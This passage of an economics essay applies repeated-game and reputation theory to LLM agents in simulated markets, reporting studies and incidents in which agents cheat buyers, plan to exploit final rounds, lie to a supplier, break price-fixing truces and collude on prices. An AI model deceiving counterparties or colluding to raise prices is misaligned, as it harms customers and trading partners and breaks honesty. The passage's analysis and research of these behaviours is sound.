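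In the running game, some of these outcomes involve regular cheating. Suppose the seller cheats on every third sale, and the buyer knows this and keeps buying. Over three rounds the seller earns 14 and the buyer 4, or about 4.67 and 1.33 a round. Each would earn only 1 a round from honest low-quality trade, so a patient buyer may put up with the cheating if the alternative is a permanent return to low quality. Permanent low-quality trade is also an equilibrium. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the theorem for several kinds of game and likewise note that constant mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

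A long record of honest sales is therefore weak evidence that a seller is honest because it fears losing customers, rather than from habit or training. A record of cheating does not refute the theory either, since cheating may also be part of an equilibrium. A better test is to change δ and see whether the seller's conduct changes with it. In the running game, if δ is below 1/3, no punishment available to the buyer can keep a profit-maximising seller honest. A seller that stayed honest under those conditions would suggest that it cares about something besides profit, or that it has miscalculated.

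Above the threshold, cooperation is possible in theory, but it takes experiments to find out how often people achieve it. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments in which people played prisoner's dilemmas that could always continue for another round. People cooperated more when cooperation was an equilibrium, but cooperation became common only when it was worth trying even for a player with serious doubts about whether the other would cooperate.

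The running game shows why such doubts matter. Imagine a buyer deciding whether to trust a seller for the first time. With probability *P* the seller will stay honest for as long as the buyer trusts it, and otherwise it will cheat at once. Compared with buying only low-quality goods, a correct guess earns the buyer an extra 3 in every round, while a wrong one costs it 5 once. Trust is worthwhile when

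3*P*/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − *P*).

When δ is 0, the minimum *P* is 5/8, the same as the earlier threshold for a single purchase. It falls to 1/2 when δ is 2/5, the seller's own threshold, and to 1/7 when δ is 0.9. A buyer that expects a long relationship can therefore reasonably try a seller that will probably cheat it.

### When everyone knows which round is the last

All these thresholds hold only if another round is always possible. If both players know that the tenth round is the last, the backward induction described earlier applies, however patient they are.

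The backward induction argument requires a great deal of the players, however. Suppose that the buyer trusts the seller until the first deception and buys only low-quality goods after it, and that later rounds count as much as early ones. A seller that is honest in all ten rounds earns 40. A seller that cheats only in the tenth round earns 42, and one that cheats in the first earns 15. If both players follow backward induction from the start, each earns 10.

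A seller that expects a trusting buyer should therefore wait until the end to cheat, and a buyer that expects this can safely trust the seller in the early rounds. Trust fails in the first round only if each player expects the other to have followed the reasoning through all ten steps. A small chance that the seller is honest by nature can also interrupt this reasoning.

People behave in roughly this way. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that people tend to settle on threshold strategies, cooperating until a certain round as long as their partner does, and defecting from then on. As players gained experience, the first defection slowly moved earlier, as backward induction suggests. The size of the payoffs and the length of the game also affected how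 much people cooperated at the start, although backward induction predicts defection from the first round regardless of either.

The unravelling may be slow partly because each step adds little to earnings. If the buyer will stop trusting in round ten, a seller that cheats in round nine earns 39, while one that stays honest through round nine earns 37.

Seller agents also seem to recognise that they can exploit a final round. Lei and colleagues questioned the GPT-4o sellers in TruthMarketTwin before the sellers acted, and in the market with ratings but no other enforcement, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game. However, the sellers did not switch to making mostly low-quality goods at the end. They made about 48 low-quality units in the first round and only 10 to 13 in each later round, though they may have mislabelled a larger share of them at the end. Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour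 fits the theory better, because it lied to the supplier it intended to use only one more time, but this is a single case.

Cooperation also depends on what agents know about when their dealings will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messaging. They cooperated between 89% and 95% of the time through round 15, the latest possible end. The researchers had not told the models about that limit, so they were playing a game of unknown length, in which conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium. If the models had known the limit, this much cooperation would have been a remarkable departure from backward induction.

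### How language models respond to a longer or shorter future

Many experiments with language models can't test this theory, because they never change the expected length of the game. Akata and colleagues always used ten rounds. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also used ten rounds, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play for larger and smaller stakes. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the threshold for cooperation unchanged, so if the models behave differently when the stakes change, the theory can't explain it. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also keeps the game at ten rounds, and varies the persona, the wording of the instructions and the format of the agents' memory.

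Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the probability that a match would end after each round, and told each model that probability, the payoffs and the history of the match. With their payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when δ, the probability of another round, is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. Only the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round falls below that threshold.

| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
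|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts for a player that cares only about its score, and GPT-4o mini did the opposite. In one match GPT-4o mini acknowledged the 75% chance of ending and cooperated anyway, saying this "could foster trust". Raising the chance of ending from 10% to 25% is a weaker test, because even at 25%, a player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection does better with grim trigger if it sees a one-in-five chance that its opponent has also chosen grim trigger.

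These rates come from small, older models, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The opponents also changed during each tournament, because strategies that scored well gained copies and those that scored badly lost them. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of five phases. Gemini therefore played many of its games against other defectors, while GPT-4o mini was eliminated before it could play many of them. This difference in opponents probably explains little of the gap, because matches were so short that most moves were opening moves, made before a model had seen its opponent act.

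Tewolde and colleagues provide broader evidence from newer models. They paired Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash with one another and with themselves in four games. Some games lasted a single round. In the others, they told the models that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, but they ran every repeated game for 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight in the results.

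In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, so only the second has a reason to cheat a cooperative partner. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5, and the one with the lower price gains a bonus at the other's expense. For each game, the table shows the grim-trigger threshold, calculated from the payoffs, and the share of the possible gains from cooperation that the models achieved.

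| Game | Lowest δ that can sustain full cooperation | Gains achieved in one round | Gains achieved with repetition (δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0.63 | 9% | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 | 10% | 77% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.25 | 6% | 36% |
| Public goods, three players | 0.50 | 3% | 33% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, these figures are also the models' cooperation rates. Repetition helped in every game, as the theory allows, but the threshold is a poor guide to how much it helped. The traveller's dilemma has the lowest threshold, yet the models achieved little more than a third of the possible gains, perhaps because there are several ways to undercut and the models must settle on one price. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a common fund. The threshold is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, but an agent that withholds its contribution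 to punish one defector also hurts the third player. Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that people may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists, and the same seems to be true of these models.

The trust game most resembles the seller and the buyer, since only one side can gain by cheating. Its results suggest that repeated dealing between two agents can support much honest trade, at least when each sees what the other just did.

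Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. The models cooperated about 86% of the time when that chance was 70%, 77% when it was 80%, and 84% when it was 90%. The lack of a trend is consistent with the theory, because all three chances are well above the 50% threshold. An experiment with chances of 30% and 40% would better test whether the models notice when cooperation stops being worthwhile.

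*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tests a wider range of discount factors (0.1, 0.5 and 0.99) in a game where agents decide whether to give to others and spread gossip about who has been generous. Most models cooperated more when future payoffs counted for more, and the effect was clearest in models built for reasoning. Because the agents relied on gossip about their partners, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dealing repeatedly with the same partner.

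An agent must also consider the future when it chooses. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, analyses two kinds of agent. The first predicts only its opponent's next move and picks the best reply. The second infers the opponent's whole strategy and compares plans for the rest of the game. Kang proves that, under certain conditions, agents of the first kind settle into an equilibrium of the single round, while those of the second come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. Kang also reports that these predictions held in simulations where copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played five repeated games against each other.

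In the running game, a seller that looks only one move ahead would cheat any buyer it expected to trust it, even if the two were almost certain to trade again.

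## How do competing sellers keep prices high, and why do their agreements break?

Sellers who fix a price are also playing a repeated game. Each could gain today by undercutting the others, but would risk losing the high price tomorrow. Economists use the term collusion for sellers holding prices above the competitive level. Collusion is explicit if the sellers agree on it in messages, and tacit if they do it without exchanging messages.

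### How patient the sellers need to be

Take the $2.15 floor that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed for water costing $1.50 a bottle, and suppose that three sellers share the day's customers equally. For every bottle sold on the street, each seller earns a third of 65 cents on average, or about 21.7 cents. A seller that drops its price to $2.14 takes all the customers for a day and earns 64 cents a bottle. Suppose its competitors respond with a permanent price war, in which everyone sells at about cost and earns nothing. Keeping to the floor pays when

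(0.65/3)/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.64, which means δ ≥ 0.66.

If δ is the chance that the market opens again tomorrow, a market at this threshold lasts about three days on average. The vending agents traded daily for a simulated year, so their δ should have been close to 1. The threat of even a short price war should then be enough to deter undercutting, because undercutting gains 42.3 cents, slightly less than the profit from two days at the floor. Impatience alone can't explain why Sol cut its price at once.

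The threshold rises with the number of sellers, because each has a smaller share to lose. It is 0.49 with two sellers, 0.80 with five and 0.90 with ten.

### Why Sol might have undercut anyway

The agents knew that the game would end after a year, but as in the ten-round game, a seller that expects the others to cooperate does best to wait. With 100 days left, a seller that waits until the last day to undercut earns about $22 in total for each bottle of daily demand, while one that undercuts today earns 64 cents and starts the price war. A known final day should therefore lead to betrayals late in the year, but Sol didn't wait. The dates on which the agents broke all fourteen truces would show whether the other betrayals came late.

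Weak punishment is a better explanation. Opus 5 matched Sol's price of $2.14. If all three sellers had stayed there, Sol would have lost only a third of a cent a day for each bottle of demand, and those losses would have taken 127 days to cancel its one-day gain. A new truce within a week would have limited the loss to about 2 cents. To make Sol's cut unprofitable within a week, its competitors would have had to lower the price to $1.96 and keep it there for all seven days.

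Storage limits, by contrast, reduce the gain from undercutting. If Sol had been able to serve only one and a half times its usual number of customers, undercutting would have earned 32 cents instead of 64, and the threshold for δ would have fallen to 0.32. But limited stock also weakens retaliation, because a competitor with an empty machine can't win customers back. According to Reece (2026), a blogger summarising TechCrunch's coverage, Sol had told the others that they would all sell out within a couple of days. If that was true, the price cut mostly meant selling the same bottles sooner for a cent less each, which helps only a seller that can restock quickly.

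Sol may also have been trying to finish first. Suppose its goal was to maximise its lead over its competitors' average earnings. When everyone keeps to the floor, they all earn the same and Sol has no lead. Undercutting puts it 64 cents ahead, and a price war that hurts everyone equally doesn't reduce that lead. Such a seller does better by undercutting, whatever its discount factor. The agents' instructions mentioned only their own balances, but Andon Labs also reports games won, and a model might well try to win if it recognises that it is in a contest.

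A seller that looks only one day ahead would also have cut its price to $2.14, because that was the most profitable price for the next day if the others stayed at $2.15. Even a short-sighted seller would benefit from proposing a price floor first, as long as the others believed the proposal, because undercutting competitors who already sell near cost brings little gain.

Weak punishment is the best-supported explanation for the broken agreements, since management ignored complaints and agents kept agreeing to new truces after breaking old ones. But the record also fits a seller that tries to outrank its rivals or one that plans only a day ahead. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by programming Sol's competitors to respond to any price cut by charging $1.96 for a week, and telling Sol this in advance. A patient seller interested only in its balance would then keep to the price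 floor, while a short-sighted or rank-driven one would still undercut it.

### Price wars that start without cheating

A price war can start even when no seller has broken the agreement. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) models firms that choose how much to produce and see only the market price. That price depends on total output and on random changes in demand, so a low price may mean either that a competitor secretly produced too much or that demand fell.

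The firms handle this by setting a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed number of periods, then return to restricting output. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes all of these price wars. The firms know this but must still go through with them, because if they forgave low prices, any firm could overproduce without being punished.

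The same logic works for vending machines if each seller can see only its own sales. Suppose that no tourists come on a fraction *α* of days. A seller that sells nothing can't tell an empty street from a competitor's secret price cut, so all three sellers treat a day without sales as the start of a price war lasting *T* days. For very patient sellers, the average daily profit, counting the wars, is

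*g* = 0.217(1 − *α*)/(1 + *αT*).

A price war costs each seller *T* days of this profit, so it deters cheating when *Tg* is at least 0.423. If the street is empty one day in twenty, the war has to last at least three days, compared with two when everyone can see a price cut. The sellers then spend about 13% of their days at war, even though none of them ever cheats. If the street is empty on more than about a third of days, no war is long enough to stop sellers from undercutting the price floor.

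A researcher needs every seller's daily prices and sales to tell such a war from a betrayal. In a betrayal, one seller's price falls first, and its sales rise while the others' fall. In a Green and Porter war, everyone's sales fall while prices are still at the floor, and the price cuts come afterwards. Messages and reasoning traces from just before the first cut can help, but the order of events is stronger evidence. Simulations record all of this, whereas such complete records of human cartels are rare. The $2.15 episode was clearly a betrayal, since Sol's price fell before Opus 5's sales did.

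### What pricing algorithms do without talking

The worry that software might collude by itself is older than LLM agents. In *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps updating its estimate of how much profit each action leads to in each situation. Two such programs repeatedly set prices for competing products and, after enough training, kept them above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and the punishment faded over several rounds. However, the training was long and costly, and competitors could easily exploit the programs, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them.

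Language models don't need such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. They couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a program. Each unit cost the seller 1. The competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) was 1.47, and a monopolist controlling both products would have charged 1.92. Customers had some preference between the products, so the cheaper seller gained customers without taking all of them.

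The agents charged more than the competitive price, and how much more depended on a few words in their instructions. Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first repeated the instruction to avoid anything that undermines profitability, while the second included encouragement to try risky experiments and a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the second version charged about 1.69 on average. Those with the first charged significantly more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their profits were close to a monopolist's. When agents with different versions competed, the one with the second version earned more.

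The result held under several changes to the set-up. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions, and found an average price of 1.79. Prices also stayed high when demand varied at random. That didn't test Green and Porter's theory, though, because the agents could always see each other's prices and so had no reason to mistake weak demand for cheating.

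Evidence on patience is mixed. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents even wrote about price wars more often. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a seller can prefer earlier profit and still be patient enough to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gave LLM agents specific discount factors and found that patient agents kept prices high while short-sighted ones priced competitively.

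In the same study, adding competitors weakened collusion. Three patient agents elevated prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. In the simple vending calculation, a discount factor of 0.95 would be high enough to sustain collusion among three, four or five sellers. The decline may therefore be due less to the incentive to cheat than to the difficulty of settling on a common price without talking. When LLM agents competed against Q-learning programs, no sustained collusion emerged within 1,000 rounds.

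Sellers can also collude by dividing up products instead of agreeing on high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), sellers of several products chose quantities instead of prices and divided the products among themselves. Opus 5 later proposed a division of products in the arena.

### What happens when agents can talk

A messaging channel makes it much easier to settle on a price. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* placed three buyers and three sellers in a sealed-bid auction for eight rounds. A matched buyer and seller traded at the midpoint of their bid and asking price. The agents' goal was to maximise profit, and they could send messages or stay silent. The instructions did not suggest coordinating.

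Models from every major developer used the channel to propose minimum prices. Some sellers also took turns making the lowest offer, which settles who gets each sale, as a price floor alone does not. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and rated each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for signs of illegal coordination. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with GPT-4o at 23% and Claude Opus 4 at 36%.

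These percentages mostly measure what agents proposed. Without a competitive price for comparison, they don't show how much the messages raised prices or whether sellers kept their word. The judge was also one of the models under test, and it sometimes counted agreements between a buyer and a seller as collusion. In one game where sellers couldn't message each other, Claude Opus 4 arranged with a buyer to trade at 52. That may break the rules of a sealed auction, but it differs greatly from fixing prices with a competitor, and in most other markets it would be ordinary haggling. The agents' instructions described them as pure "execution algorithms" and left risk checks to another system, which may have made them less cautious.

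*Evaluating LLM agent collusion in double auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) studies collusion in markets where buyers and sellers both submit offers. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) cites it as evidence that LLM agents coordinate in auctions, but argues that most such studies measure only outcomes.

### Do high prices show that anyone enforces them?

A price above the competitive level may come from a cartel, or from agents that never found the competitive price. If two agents both happen to set prices by doubling their costs, they may earn a cartel's profits even though each ignores the other. Economic theory counts high prices as collusion only if sellers would respond to a rival's price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable.

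Fish and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that their agents behaved this way. Agents tended to lower their prices after a competitor did. The researchers also rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a warning to avoid price wars, which raised its next price by about 0.04. Notes about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. This experiment is good evidence that fear of a price war affects prices, although replacing the notes also erased other things the agent had written. The experiment doesn't show that the competitor would have started a war.

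Tran and Yu tested this directly by copying a running market and making one seller in the copy cut its price for a single round, usually by 10%. Both versions used the same random numbers, so any later difference between them should come from the cut, apart from some unavoidable noise in how the models run. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one is made to drop to 1.63, the other matches the cut in full by also dropping to 1.63.

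Even without collusion, a seller in this market that cares only about its current profit matches 29% to 44% of a competitor's price cut. Tran and Yu therefore looked for a larger response and checked whether the cut was still profitable. The table shows some of their results, with profit measured on a scale from 0 for the competitive level to 1 for a monopoly.

| Agent | Profit | Competitor's response, as a share of the cut | Did the cut pay? |
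|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.18 | 0.23 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.21 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheater | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |

The Q-learning programs did punish, as Calvano and colleagues had found. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) applied a similar test to learning algorithms and found one round of punishment followed by a gradual return to high prices. This is far milder than the permanent price war in the vending calculation.

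Of the nine language models that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished. It reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was 14% above the competitive level, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Fish and colleagues' longer runs, GPT-5.2's average profit was about 22% above the competitive level. Both studies suggest that the model sometimes colludes, but far less reliably than a profit-maximising cartel would.

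Many of the other models seem to have had trouble finding a good price. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, six of the seven prices they checked moved relative to the competitive price. This change of scale should not matter to a seller, so the result suggests that the models were anchoring on the numbers they were given. Tran and Yu also told gpt-oss-20b to consider only the current round, which gave it no reason to punish anyone. Its prices still followed its competitor's, much as those of Fish and colleagues' agents had, so that pattern alone is not evidence of punishment.

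The last two rows of the table show that you can't tell from prices alone whether sellers would respond to a price cut. Tran and Yu trained copies of a very small model by rewarding profit over many rounds. Copies that practised against tit-for-tat learned to keep prices high because cutting them had brought retaliation, while copies that practised against a frequent cheater learned to match its cuts. When each model then played against a copy of itself, both pairs charged twice their cost and earned nearly the same profits, but only the pair trained against the cheater responded to a cut.

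Even this enforcement was fragile, because training against the cheater produced a pair that enforced high prices in only four of nine attempts, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. None of the models learned the deeper price war that would have deterred the cheater, because each tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. When Tran and Yu added price wars to the training, the models learned to fight them, though mostly only in the situations they had practised. These models are tiny compared with those in the vending arena, but they show that agents can fail to punish because they rarely consider it, even when punishing would be profitable.

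*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that what matters for policy is whether high prices emerge and last, and that the models are too opaque for any other practical test. Customers do pay too much whether or not anyone enforces the high price. But Tran and Yu's experiment shows that a better test is feasible wherever researchers can copy the market, and its result affects the remedy. A new seller can undercut the high price and profit if nobody enforces it, but may give up or join the existing sellers if they punish price cuts.

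Whether a price cut counts as punishment also depends on the market. Opus 5 matched Sol's one-cent cut, which would count as punishment in Tran and Yu's market. But on their street, customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine, so a seller that cared only about the next day's profit would have cut further, to $2.13.

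## When does an agent gain by building a reputation, and when by abandoning it?

In the games described so far, the players know what the others want, and a bad record matters only because other players choose to react to it. In models of reputation, players are unsure what the others want. A buyer may not know whether a seller would cheat for an extra $2 or stay honest whatever the gain, and the seller's record provides some evidence of which is true.

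In the simplest models, a player is one of two types. A commitment type always acts the same way, for example honestly, even when another action would give it a higher payoff. A strategic type does whatever gives it the highest payoff over the whole game, which can include imitating a commitment type for a while.

### How a small doubt keeps a seller honest

These models began as an answer to a puzzle about threats. The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store that faces one potential competitor in each of many towns, one town after another. If the store fights the first few with ruinously low prices, the rest should presumably stay away. But backward induction implies that every competitor will enter. The store won't fight in the last town, because it has nobody left to deter, so fighting in the town before it would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies back to the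 first town.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by having competitors believe there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. A store that doesn't enjoy it will still fight in the early towns to keep competitors unsure, so competitors stay out. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same pattern with a different kind of uncertainty. Their store always loses money by fighting, but competitors think it might follow a simple rule, such as always fighting. That assumption suits software quite well, since some trading programs do follow a fixed rule.

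The same idea works in the seller-and-buyer game. Suppose both players know there will be ten rounds, and later rounds count as much as early ones. In each round, the buyer either accepts the seller's claim of high quality or refuses it, and if it refuses, both get 0. The buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the seller is committed to honesty. As in a single sale, it buys when it thinks the seller is at least 50% likely to be honest.

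Bayes' rule gives the buyer's new belief after an honest delivery. If *μ* is its belief that the seller is committed and *h* is the chance that a strategic seller would be honest in that round, the new belief is

*μ* / (*μ* + (1 − *μ*)*h*).

We can work out what a strategic seller does by reasoning backward from the last round. It cheats in round ten, so to buy, the buyer needs a belief of at least 1/2 that the seller is the honest type. In round nine a belief of 1/4 is enough, because a strategic seller can be honest just often enough that an honest delivery doubles the belief to 1/2. The required belief halves again with each earlier round, to 1/8 in round eight and 1/16 in round seven. The table shows the equilibrium, assuming that every delivery so far has been honest.

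| Round | Belief that the seller is committed | Chance that the buyer buys | Chance that a strategic seller cheats if the buyer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 10% | 100% | 22% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 33% | 57% |
| 9 | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% | 100% |

In round one, *h* is 1 and the belief stays at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. In round seven, a strategic seller is honest 78% of the time, so an honest delivery raises the belief to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.78), or about 12.5%. In round eight, it is honest 43% of the time, and another honest delivery doubles the belief to 25%. From then on, the buyer buys one time in three, which leaves a strategic seller indifferent between cheating and honesty. Cheating gains it 2 now, while honesty gives it a one-in-three chance of earning 6 in the next round, which is also worth 2 on average.

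A strategic seller makes $30 on average in this equilibrium, $24 of it in the first six rounds. If the buyer knew for certain that the seller was strategic, the seller could not sell any units as high quality.

The buyer learns nothing about the seller's type from the first six honest deliveries, because both types would have made them. A clean record over the whole game isn't much better evidence, because the buyer usually refuses to buy after round seven, so about 60% of strategic sellers finish all ten rounds without having cheated anyone.

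The initial doubt can be tiny if the game is long. Kreps and Wilson note that a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing a store that enjoys fighting keeps competitors out as long as more than ten towns remain. In a seller-and-buyer game of 100 rounds, the same chance that the seller is committed to honesty would keep a strategic seller honest for the first 90 rounds. Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that competitors may stay away even if they all know that the store dislikes fighting, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it.

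Some changes to the set-up weaken the result. If the buyer can choose honest low-quality goods instead, it must see at least a 5/8 chance that the seller is committed to honesty before trusting it in the last round, and a strategic seller is certain to be honest for only five rounds instead of six. The result also requires a patient seller. A strategic seller with a discount factor below 1/3 would cheat its first customer, so a buyer that sees only a 10% chance that the seller is committed would never buy.

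An agent can also build a reputation for toughness, as the chain store does. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the competitor also has a reputation to protect, and the two may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first. Claude Opus 4.8 was trying to build this kind of reputation when it warned a competitor that it had "far deeper reserves", but words alone would do little to establish it. If one of the water sellers had answered Sol's price cut with a week of prices near cost, it would have lost money that week but might have deterred later cuts by Sol and any other competitor that was watching.

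Reputation affects what an agent earns only if buyers act on it. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a simulated used-car market with twelve buyers and twelve sellers, some of them controlled by a single dishonest operator. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the operator's sellers fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, yet buyers running on three leading models did not use this difference systematically. The buyers still had some defense against dishonest sellers, who took only 10–17% of the revenue when they made up nine of the twelve.

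### How long an honest newcomer has to wait

The ten-round calculation depends on exact payoffs and a known final round. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result for a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once and sees all past play. Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is committed to the fixed strategy it would most like to be known for. Then, in every Nash equilibrium, a patient enough player earns nearly as much as if it could bind itself to that strategy.

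When buyers are certain what type of seller they face, a patient seller and its buyers could settle on anything from honest trade to permanent low quality, so observing cooperation does little to confirm the theory. If buyers see a small chance that the seller is committed to high quality, the equilibria that are bad for a patient seller are ruled out.

The argument needs only Bayes' rule. Suppose that buyers start with belief *μ* in the honest type and buy once they expect honesty with probability *p*. Suppose also that everyone learns the quality of the goods at the end of each round, sold or not. If a buyer refuses, it must have expected honesty with a probability below *p*. When the goods turn out to be high quality after all, the belief in the honest type grows by a factor of more than 1/*p*. After *k* such rounds it is greater than *μ*/*p*^*k*, and since a probability can't exceed 1,

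*k* ≤ ln *μ* / ln *p*.

With *μ* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.5, the limit is 6.6, so a seller that always acts honestly faces at most six rounds of distrust. The limit doesn't depend on how long the market lasts or which other types of seller buyers consider possible.

Six rounds of distrust can still be expensive for a seller that discounts later rounds heavily. If they all come at the start, and the seller makes each unit in advance and loses the $4 it cost when nobody buys, its average discounted payoff per round is about $3.53 when δ is 0.99. When δ is 0.9, the payoff is only about 25 cents, less than the $1 a round from honest low-quality trade.

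The bigger problem is the assumption that everyone sees the quality of unsold goods. In the seller-and-buyer game, a buyer learns the quality only by buying, so a refused seller that would have been honest leaves the same record as one that would have cheated. Fudenberg and Levine modify their result for cases like this, where other players can't always tell strategies apart.

A newcomer may then never be able to build a reputation. Suppose 1% of new sellers are committed to honesty, 39% are strategic, and 60% always pass off low quality as high. Even if every strategic seller were honest, a newcomer's claim of high quality would be true only 40% of the time. No one-time buyer accepts the claim, so later buyers learn nothing, and the next newcomer faces the same odds.

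A discount could get such a seller started. At those odds, a unit is worth $7.20 to the buyer (0.4 × $12 + 0.6 × $4), so an introductory price slightly below that, instead of $8, would be enough. TruthMarketTwin fixes its prices, but Lei and colleagues describe another option, in which the seller delivers high quality under a low-quality label and accepts the $1 loss in return for a good rating. A buyer that expects to come back also has a reason to experiment, since it will benefit from what it learns. Newcomers are therefore worst off where each buyer shops once and the price is fixed.

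### Why good names fade

When buyers can't tell accidents from cheating, one bad delivery does little damage to a strong reputation. Suppose one honest delivery in ten arrives damaged, and buyers are 99% sure the seller is committed to honesty. If they believe a strategic seller would cheat half the time, a single bad delivery lowers their confidence only to about 95%. A strategic seller with such a strong reputation can therefore cheat occasionally with almost no damage to it.

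But it can't do so forever. If it cheats now and then, its customers will eventually receive more bad deliveries than accidents can explain. If it never cheats, buyers eventually become so sure of it that they overlook bad deliveries, and cheating becomes worthwhile. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that under such monitoring no player can permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew the player's type. Unconditional honesty is such conduct, because a strategic seller would do better by cheating if its customers never reacted.

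This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, because a patient seller can collect most of the value of a good reputation before it disappears, which may take a very long time. Honest trade can continue afterwards if buyers punish bad deliveries, as in an ordinary repeated game. The threat of punishment then keeps the seller honest, and uncertainty about its type no longer matters.

An agent's reputation can last if others keep having new reasons to doubt what type of agent it is. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* deals with a player whose type may change without others noticing. Markets of LLM agents fit this description better than most human ones, because the operator of a seller account can replace the model or rewrite its instructions overnight. Buyers who remember this will never be completely sure of the seller, so a few bad deliveries will always worry them, and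 the seller will always have a reason to protect its reputation.

Short records lead a seller to repeatedly build up trust and then exploit it. *Limited Records and Reputation*, by Liu and Skrzypacz, studies buyers who see only a seller's last *K* actions. In a simplified version with digital goods, a low-quality copy costs the seller nothing, and buyers see only the last delivery. They order ten units if it was honest and one if it wasn't. A seller that is always honest earns $40 a round. One that cheats on every large order earns $80, then earns $4 on the small honest sale that restores its record, for an average of $42 a round.

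Buyers may tolerate this. The cheat has a clean record only half the time, so if more than a third of sellers are committed to honesty, most clean records belong to honest sellers. Large orders are then still worth placing. Small orders are safe too, because a seller restoring its record wants to be honest. In Liu and Skrzypacz's work, even buyers who know a seller is opportunistic may trust it while its record is improving, and later buyers who don't know bear the loss.

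A slightly longer memory would stop the cheating in this example. If buyers saw the last two deliveries, a cheating seller would have to make two small honest sales after every large dishonest one, and its average would fall to about $29. A buyer agent that can use only its latest few messages therefore gives sellers more reason to cheat than one that keeps a record of each seller.

### When looking honest does harm

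In all these models, a concern for reputation makes the seller behave better, at least for a while. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that it can also make the seller behave worse and destroy every gain from trade. The paper's best-known example is a car mechanic. Suppose half of all cars need a new engine, half need only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. A dishonest mechanic replaces every engine, and customers think a given mechanic has a 10% chance of being dishonest.

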